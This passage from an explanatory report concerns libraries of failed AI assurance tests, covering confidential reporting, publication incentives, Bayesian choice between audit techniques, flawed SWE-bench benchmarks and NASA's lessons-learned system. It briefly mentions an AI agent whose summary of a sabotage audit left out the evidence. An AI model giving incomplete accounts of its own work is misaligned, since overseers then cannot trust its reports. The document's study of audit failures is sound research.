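Venues of either kind address only the reluctance of journals and conferences to publish failures. They cannot help when a contract forbids disclosure, and they do little about the two-thirds of null results that nobody writes up. Some failures also become influential without such a venue. Google DeepMind's team published its negative results on sparse autoencoders in an online post, where other researchers found and used them.

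### Confidential reports to a neutral body

Aviation collects reports of failures from people who could lose their licence for admitting them. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report what went wrong, and NASA removes identifying details and shares the lessons. Its promise of confidentiality is credible because it has no power to punish anyone. To encourage reporting, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. Accidents and crimes are not protected.

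A similar body for AI assurance could collect accounts of audits that missed something. It would reduce the fear of embarrassment and, if lawmakers agreed, the fear of lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted "safe harbors", which are legal protections for good-faith safety research and auditing. Protection would depend on the auditor following established good practice, so that it does not excuse careless work.

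Aviation's anonymity and its incentive to report would both be hard to copy. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so removing the name and date from a report does a lot to hide who wrote it. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a report that describes the model's size, its training and the missed flaw could identify the developer. Anonymity would work much better for hiring tools, which thousands of companies use. Aviation regulators can encourage reporting by waiving a penalty, but much of AI assurance has no penalty to waive, because no rule requires the auditor to be right.

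Confidential reports also cannot be used to calculate a success rate. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often something happens. A library should therefore keep these reports as descriptions of how a technique can fail, but exclude them when calculating how often it fails.

### Making publication a condition of the money

A funder can overcome nearly every reason that failures go unreported by paying only for work whose results will be published. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that pays for trials of teaching programmes in English schools, appoints independent evaluators and publishes their reports whatever they find. In 2019, Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis analysed 141 large trials commissioned by the Foundation and a US government body with a similar role. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations,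 enough to move a pupil in the middle of a class of 100 up two or three places.

An average this close to zero is what we would expect if funders publish their disappointing results, but it could also mean that these programmes were weak. Many of the published trials still could not distinguish a worthwhile effect from none, because the average confidence interval was 0.30 standard deviations wide. Funders that require publication should also require trials large enough to detect a worthwhile effect.

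Funding research is not enough to get negative results published unless somebody also enforces a rule requiring it. *From case-control averages to validated subgroups*, a review of research on psychiatric biomarkers, cites figures for 238 completed trials funded by the Stanley Medical Research Institute, an American charity. Researchers published 86% of the positive trials and 53% of the negative ones.

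The UK government could apply such a rule to the £11 million fund for new assurance methods announced in its roadmap, which was due to open for applications in spring 2026. It could hold back the last part of each grant until the recipient submits a case record, with the seven core fields complete, for every test the grant paid for. This would cost the government almost nothing and take recipients perhaps a day's work per test. Some firms might decline the money on those terms, and the library would lose their results. Most of the audits that companies buy involve no grant, so a funder's rule would reach only a small part of the market.

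### Letting the machine keep the log

Much of the effort of recording a failure goes into writing it up, and automated researchers reduce that effort. When an AI agent runs an experiment, its transcript shows what it tried and what happened, including the attempts it gave up on. AuditBench, for example, could report a success rate for every set-up, including those that did worse than chat alone, because an agent did the auditing.

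Selective reporting also becomes easier when attempts take little effort. If a technique has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% threshold still has a 5% chance of showing one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. With three independent tests, the chance of at least one false success is 14%. With 20, which an agent could run overnight, it is 64%. A contributor who used an agent should therefore report how many runs the agent started, not only how many it finished, and the system that launches the runs should count them.

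Before a transcript can serve as a case record, somebody has to work out whether the technique failed or the agent made a mistake. The agent's summary may leave out the evidence, as it did in the sabotage audit described earlier. It would be sensible for software to fill in the versions, settings, number of runs and raw scores, and for a person to write the claim and check the verdict on a sample of cases.

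### Too many failures, and dangerous ones

Collecting more failures could make a library worse if many of the reports are low-effort. Lee, who argues for publishing more failures, warns that a flood of such reports could do more harm than publishing too few, as happens now. Reviewers are already under severe pressure. By his figures, submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026.

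Lee proposes sorting failures into three types. A methodological failure comes from a flawed test, a substantive null result comes from a sound one, and an ambiguous failure could be either. He thinks substantive null results are almost always worth publishing, but flawed tests are worth publishing only if the mistake is common enough that others need the warning. He has not tested whether people can apply the categories consistently. He also argues that language models have made searching so easy that a reader no longer has to read everything. That is plausible for finding a record but less so for judging it, because a search tool will retrieve a badly run test as easily as a good one.

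Filtering for quality could also bring the bias back. Suppose contributors submit every result, but the staff reject half the failures as poor work and only a tenth of the successes. A technique that works 40% of the time would then appear to work about 55% of the time. Tests that report failures might deserve more rejections if they tend to be worse tests, but staff who can see the result will find it hard to judge this fairly, which is a good reason to hide the result until they decide. They could also accept short notices of failure without a full review, provided that the library lists them separately and leaves them out of its success rates.

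Other findings of failure are valid but unsafe to publish in full, because a precise account of what a safeguard misses could show people how to get past it. The usual answer is tiered access, which gives some readers more detail than others. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for audits. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report.

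For most decisions readers have to make, the public tier would be enough. The recruitment company needs to know that an audit missed three in ten planted preferences, how strong they were and what sort of model was involved. It doesn't need the altered training data. Someone choosing a safeguard for a chatbot needs the failure rate, the number of attempts and the version, but not the attacks that succeeded.

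A public entry that only names the weak spot would not be enough for a researcher who wants to recheck the result, or for a developer who wants to fix the same weakness in another product. They would have to apply for access to the details, and each person the library lets in makes a leak more likely. Sometimes naming the weak spot is enough for readers to work out how to exploit it. In those cases the library can borrow a practice from software security, where researchers commonly give a company around 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. The delay helps less if the flaw has no known repair, and the library may then have to withhold the description indefinitely.

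The greater risk is that companies would use the restricted tier to hide ordinary embarrassments. Two rules would limit this. Every restricted record should have a public entry giving the technique, the broad type of flaw, and the result with its denominator, unless publishing the result would itself be dangerous. This is so that the failure still counts in the technique's success rate. Someone other than the company or the vendor should decide what to redact. The company should be able to correct factual errors but not change the verdict.

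## Choosing a technique from the records

Someone who has to pick a technique will rarely find a record of its use on a system exactly like their own. They have to find the closest records, decide how much weight each deserves, and check the answer before relying on it. The following order suits most choices:

1. State the claim that the technique has to support, and what a miss and a false alarm would each cost.
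2. Find records that tested that claim, including failures and inconclusive results.
3. Judge how similar the system, the access and the stakes are.
4. Discount for age and for who reported the result.
5. Compare costs.
6. Try the leading candidates on a small test with planted flaws.
7. Record the outcome, including the techniques rejected and the reasons.

Choosing a technique from the records is a form of case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solutions to old ones. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, described it as a cycle of four tasks: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. Retrieving means finding similar past cases, and reusing means applying their solution, often with changes. Revising is easy to skip, but *Towards case-based medical learning in radiological decision making using content-based image retrieval* summarizes the cycle and treats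 the adapted solution as only a suggestion until somebody has tested it and made any corrections. Retaining means adding the tested solution to the collection as a new case.

### Finding a close case

The claim should be narrow enough to make a search useful. "Our model is fair" would match almost every bias audit in a library, so the recruitment company would do better with "our model does not reject applicants for living in a particular area". It should search by claim before technique, because a search for "bias audit" returns only the technique the company already had in mind.

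When comparing a record with a new case, the differences that matter are the ones that could change whether the technique works. Suppose the search finds two records of the same audit technique, one used on a chatbot that interviews job candidates and the other on a bank's model that uses postcodes to score loan applications. The bank's record is probably the better guide, even though the chatbot is also for hiring. Like the company's model, the bank's model turns a form into a score, and the flaw would enter through the same data, the postcode.

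Access is simpler to judge. If an audit succeeded because the auditor had the training data, and the company's vendor will not release any, the record is weak evidence of what an auditor could do with outputs alone. Stakes affect which of a technique's errors matter, though not whether it works. A company may accept many false alarms if a person can reread every flagged application, but may not if each alarm would force it to withdraw its model.

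The solution may also need adapting. If the bank had 5,000 applicants in each area and the company has 40, the company will have to group its areas before comparing pass rates. The bank's success rate then applies less directly, because the company is no longer using quite the same technique. Large changes can take a method outside its intended purpose, as happened with the four-fifths rule.

Case-based reasoning assumes that similar problems have similar solutions. Nobody yet knows how well this assumption holds for assurance techniques, which is the main reason for the test in step 6.

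### Keeping effect, cost and strength of evidence apart

People in education have more experience of summarising evidence for busy readers than people in AI assurance. The What Works Clearinghouse rates a study's soundness separately from its findings. The Education Endowment Foundation's toolkit for English schools rates each teaching approach on its average effect in months of progress, its cost, and the strength of the evidence.

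The Foundation's trial reports have a similar layout. *Evidence-based literacy support* (Lord, Rabiasz and colleagues, 2017) tested nine ways of getting research evidence to primary schools. The cheapest cost £0.09 per pupil per year and had an estimated effect of 0.00 standard deviations on English scores. The most expensive cost £10.77 and had an estimated effect of 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.14. The findings have the Foundation's top rating for security, five padlocks out of five. A head teacher can see from one table that paying about 120 times as much bought no clear improvement, and that the finding is fairly reliable.

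A case library should show a technique's success rate, cost and quality of evidence in separate columns, and let readers decide how to trade them off. A single overall score can hide the fact that a technique doesn't work. For example, a technique that scored five out of five for secure evidence, five for low cost and zero for effect would average more than three.

### A worked choice

Suppose the recruitment company has narrowed its search to two audits. In these records, a success means the audit found a real flaw.

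| | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| **Successes** | 9 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
| **Who reported them** | The vendor | Independent testers |
| **Systems** | Mostly chatbots | Models that score applications |
| **Price per audit** | £3,000 | £8,000 |

Technique A has a reported success rate of 90%, compared with 60% for technique B, but A's rate needs correcting for selective reporting. If A's vendor is four times as likely to report a success as a failure, A's one reported failure should count as four. With 9 successes and 4 failures, A's corrected rate is 9 ÷ 13, or about 69%.

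Because A's cases involved different systems, the company then decides to count each as one fifth of a case, so the ten cases count as two. At a 69% success rate, that is 1.38 successes and 0.62 failures. It counts B's 20 cases in full because they are independent and the systems are similar.

Two cases are too few to give a sensible rate by themselves, so the company needs a starting assumption, which statisticians call a prior. A uniform prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before anyone looks at the records. In practice, it means adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each technique:

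estimate = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

For A, this is 2.38 ÷ 4, or 0.60. For B, it is 13 ÷ 22, or 0.59. The standard deviation, which measures how uncertain each estimate is, comes from

standard deviation = √[estimate × (1 − estimate) ÷ (cases + 3)]

This gives 0.22 for A and 0.10 for B. A's lead of 30 percentage points has almost disappeared, and its estimate is about twice as uncertain as B's. A's true rate has about a 21% chance of being below 40%, and about the same chance of being above 80%. For B, those chances are about 4% and 1%.

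The difference in uncertainty matters if the company will use the same audit for years, because a bad choice would fail repeatedly. It would not matter if the company needed only one audit and had no time for a test, because the chance that a single audit succeeds equals the estimate.

With the estimates so close, price becomes important. What better detection is worth depends on three things:

value = chance of a flaw × extra detection rate × cost of a miss

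If the model has a 20% chance of being flawed and a missed flaw would cost £200,000, then each extra 10 percentage points of detection is worth £4,000 per audit. B costs £5,000 more than A, so its detection rate would need to be at least 12.5 points higher to justify the price. A is the better buy on these figures, but they leave out false alarms, which the company should compare in the same way.

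### How the choice depends on judgement

The successes, failures and prices come from records. The judgements are the reporting ratio of four, the weight of one fifth, the full weight for B, the uniform prior, the chance of a flaw and the cost of a miss. The table shows A's estimate under different judgements. B's is 0.59 throughout.

| Vendor reports successes | A's cases count in full | Count as one half | Count as one fifth |
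|---|---|---|---|
| As often as failures | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Twice as often | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Four times as often | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Eight times as often | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The reporting ratio has a larger effect on which technique comes out ahead than the weight given to A's cases, which mostly affects how sure the company can be. B leads once the ratio passes about 4.2 if A's cases count at one fifth weight, and about 5.8 if they count at full weight.

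The prior strongly affects A's estimate, because A's records count for only two cases and the prior adds two imaginary ones. Someone who thinks most audits disappoint might start with one imaginary success and three imaginary failures. That would lower A's estimate to 0.40 but B's only to 0.54, so B would be clearly better at detection and, at these prices, worth the extra money.

A manager who prefers A could easily make judgements that favour it. The company should therefore write down the ratio, the weights and the prior before looking at the results, ideally after two people have chosen them separately. It should also avoid penalising a record twice for the same fault. Here the ratio already allows for the vendor's missing failures, so the weight of one fifth should reflect only the difference between systems and any doubt about how the vendor decided what counted as a success.

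A mature library could replace some of these guesses with measurements. Suppose vendors report 90% success for a group of techniques, and independent testers find 60% for the same techniques on similar systems. Vendors report 9 successes per failure and testers find 1.5, which implies that vendors are about six times as likely to report a success as a failure, unless their audits really were better. The library could publish that ratio.

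### Testing the candidates

The company can now plant ten flaws in copies of its model, see how many each audit finds, and add the results to its existing totals.

| Flaws found out of 10 | A's new estimate | B's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The test moves A's estimate much more than B's because the company knew less about A. If it can afford to test only one of them, it should test A. It can also fix its decision in advance: choose A if the audit finds seven or more flaws, choose B if it finds five or fewer, and let price decide if it finds six. (A company that was prepared to miss a few more flaws to save £5,000 could set a lower bar for A.)

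This counts each planted flaw as a full case, so the flaws should vary and resemble those the company worries about. The company also needs some copies without flaws to measure false alarms.

The record of the outcome should include the test results, the judgements and why the company rejected the other audit. If the company chooses A and later discovers a flaw that A missed, it can check the entry to see whether the records were wrong or it gave them the wrong weight.

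### How a recommended benchmark goes out of date

A record can become misleading even if nobody edits it, and two coding benchmarks show how quickly this can happen. Both use real changes to software projects. An AI model is given a description of a problem, and hidden tests are run on the code it writes.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) released a human-checked version of an existing benchmark and described it as more reliable. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three reviewers for each, and the final set contained 500. The new version became a standard measure of progress.

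Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdrew that support. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- 35.5% had tests that demanded details the problem never specified, such as a function with a particular name.
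- 18.8% had tests for features that the description did not mention.
- 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that were hard for o3. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and this audit did not cover the other 362. Choosing problems that a model fails also helps find tests that are too strict, but it tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because those let wrong solutions pass.

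OpenAI also found that the models had been trained on some of the answers. For certain tasks, every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of the original fix or the problem's wording. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which seemed less affected by such leaks.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted that recommendation in July 2026, about five months after it was made. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers working in parallel, with five on each task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall.

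The engineers flagged 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks for tests that let incomplete work pass, while the agents flagged 4.1%. The best models had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but if 30% of tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound. Even a model that solved every sound task would have needed to pass about 75 broken ones to reach that score, and tests that accept incomplete work help explain how models could do so.

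A replacement benchmark needs to be checked for every fault that disqualified its predecessor. In February, OpenAI said it preferred Pro because it had fewer leaked answers. The February article does not report an audit of Pro's tests, although faulty tests were one of the two arguments against the earlier benchmark.

Existing faults in a test also matter more as models improve, because they cause a larger share of the failures that look like gaps in ability. Suppose that 10 tasks in 100 reject every correct answer. Those tasks account for a fifth of the failures when a model solves 50 tasks, and two-thirds when it solves 85.

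### Review dates and superseded records

Reviewing what has changed, and what nobody has yet checked, is more useful than discounting evidence by a fixed amount for each year of age, though the discount would be simple to apply. The benchmarks had faults from the start, and their value as evidence dropped when somebody looked for those faults, rather than steadily with age.

A record should be reviewed when the technique changes, when a new generation of systems appears, or when a set period has passed, whichever comes first. OpenAI's two recommendations lasted about 18 months and 5 months, so a yearly review would have been too slow for the second. Three months seems sensible for a test of abilities that are improving fast, and a year for an audit of a small sifting model that rarely changes. These periods are based on only two cases, so a library's maintainers should adjust them as they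 learn how long their own records last.

A sharp rise in a benchmark's scores should prompt an earlier review. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which could reflect rapid progress, leaked answers or lenient tests. Only a fresh check can show which. Tests built from public material need particular attention because their answers can enter a model's training data at any time.

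When a review finds a problem, the library should change the record's status and keep the text. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* does something close to this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, still has a page for the benchmark but labels it "Flawed". Four labels would cover most cases:

| Status | Meaning | How to use the record |
|---|---|---|
| **Current** | Somebody has reviewed it on time | Give it full weight if the system is similar |
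| **Overdue** | The review date has passed | Reduce its weight and check what has changed |
| **Superseded** | A newer record covers the same claim | Follow the link, unless the older version is still in use |
| **Withdrawn** | Somebody has found a serious fault in the test | Do not use it to support the claim |

Each change of status needs a date, a reason and links in both directions between the old and new records. Without those links, someone who finds only OpenAI's February article will see its advice to use SWE-bench Pro and may follow it. The library should also identify every record that relied on the withdrawn test, since a mitigation that "improved coding scores" may have improved them only on broken tasks.

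People who relied on an old record need to see what changed, and part of its result may still be valid. OpenAI still says SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress after its release, so a comparison of two models from 2024, much weaker than the leading models in 2026, may still be valid even though a comparison of those leading models is not.

### Whether anyone uses a library

Recording cases is wasted effort if people choose techniques without looking at the records. NASA has run a library of this kind, the Lessons Learned Information System, since the 1990s, and auditors have examined it twice.

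The US General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, examined NASA's lessons-learned system after the loss of two Mars spacecraft raised concern that the agency was not learning from its past. For its report *NASA* (2002), GAO surveyed all 192 of NASA's programme and project managers, and 115 replied. Under NASA's guidelines, managers were supposed to consult the system before major milestones, but 27% had not heard of it before the survey. About 58% said that NASA's systems did not let them retrieve the right lesson at the right time, and 53% found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time.

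NASA's system held more than 900 lessons, and nobody checked whether they were still current after they went in. One official said reading through them took about two weeks. Managers learned mainly from project reviews, briefings and conversations with colleagues. Some were reluctant to submit failures for fear of looking like bad managers. NASA counted how often people opened and searched the system, but not how often they applied a lesson.

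NASA then improved the search function and accepted entries in more formats. Ten years later, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) surveyed the managers of 28 of the 32 science and space flight projects launched between January 2005 and May 2011. Sixteen had used the system, but only 6 of them found it useful. Twelve had contributed to it. The two surveys used different questions and different groups, so we can't tell from them whether use rose or fell, but better search had not solved the problem.

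Rules and money had not solved the problem either. NASA's rules were stricter when GAO found so many managers unaware of the system. From 2007, NASA's policy no longer explicitly required managers to use it, and called for lessons only when a project closed, by which time the people who remembered them might have left. Only two of NASA's ten centres fully followed its procedure for handling lessons. Of these two, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory contributed 71 lessons in six years and the Glenn Research Center contributed 6. Over three of those years, Glenn received about $470,000 and the laboratory $70,000, although Glenn's money also paid for work across the agency.

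NASA's chief engineer defended the system as a worthwhile investment, citing its monthly usage figures. The NASA Office of Inspector General remained sceptical, which seems reasonable because the figures don't measure whether a search helped. Neither audit tested whether projects that used the system went better than those that did not.

### Sending evidence to 12,500 schools

Education researchers have more directly tested the effect of sharing evidence. In the *'Literacy Octopus' Dissemination Trial*, Lord, Rabiasz and colleagues (2017) randomly divided 12,500 English primary schools into five groups of 2,500. Four groups received research-based materials on teaching literacy, each from a different provider, and the fifth received nothing. One group's package included a magazine, a fortnightly email and access to a searchable database of evidence on teaching programmes, much like a case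 library.

The materials did not raise pupils' English scores. The estimated effect was 0.01 standard deviations in every group, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.03. At the top of that range, a pupil in the middle of a class of 100 would move up about one place. An analysis of the next year's pupils found no effect either. This null result is unusually informative because the trial, which covered more than 80% of England's primary schools, was large enough to rule out all but tiny effects.

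The smaller companion trial, which tested the nine approaches described earlier, included 823 schools. Some of those schools were also invited to seminars, training sessions or webinars. Lord and colleagues again found no effect on English scores, though in this trial the intervals include effects of up to about 0.15. They also found no change in teachers' use of research, but have limited confidence in that result because few teachers returned the questionnaires.

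Of the 540 schools offered something, just over four in ten did not engage at all. Teachers said they lacked time, or that the events were at a bad time or in the wrong place. But low engagement is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because schools that engaged more did not get better results. The Education Endowment Foundation concluded that resources and light-touch help are unlikely to make a difference on their own, and moved towards more structured support.

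These trials are strong evidence against simply mailing a library's contents to people. They are weaker evidence about a library that people consult when they have a decision to make, since most of the schools had not asked for the materials. Test scores are also many steps removed from reading a magazine. A library could change which audit a company buys without measurably reducing unfair rejections, and the change in purchase would be easier to detect. So far, the only evidence on how a library affects choices comes from the student trial of testing techniques in Madrid, where choices were faster but not better.

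### Putting the search where the decision is

The most promising remedy is to require a search when somebody approves a purchase or a release. This can go wrong, as it did at NASA. One manager there told the Inspector General's auditors that the project had found nothing useful in the system, but "we were able to say that we had checked this box".

A form that asks only whether someone has searched invites that response. The recruitment company's approval form should instead ask for the claim, the closest record, and the reason for following it or setting it aside. The signer should return the form if the reason would fit any record. "No close record" must be accepted as an answer, since several NASA managers said their projects were too unusual for other people's lessons to apply. The library can use those answers to list tests worth commissioning.

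The search also has to be quick, because few people will spend two weeks reading before they buy a £3,000 audit. A librarian who knows the collection could send the three closest records within a day, with their effect, cost and strength of evidence side by side. Asking a librarian would also suit how people prefer to learn, since NASA's managers relied on conversations with colleagues and put mentoring first among their suggested improvements.

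If the library records who relied on each entry, it can alert those people when the entry's status changes. NASA managers asked for alerts of this kind, and one suggested tailoring them because too much material hides what matters. For example, a company that had chosen a coding model by its SWE-bench Pro score would have had good reason to read a single alert in July 2026, but not a monthly bulletin.

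No trial has shown that any of these measures works, but a library could run one cheaply. It could ask companies to name their preferred technique, then give a randomly chosen half of them the librarian's three records before they all make a final choice. If 20% of companies would change their minds anyway and the records raised that to 40%, about 80 companies in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The library could then run the techniques chosen by both groups on the same planted flaws to find out whether the new choices were better.
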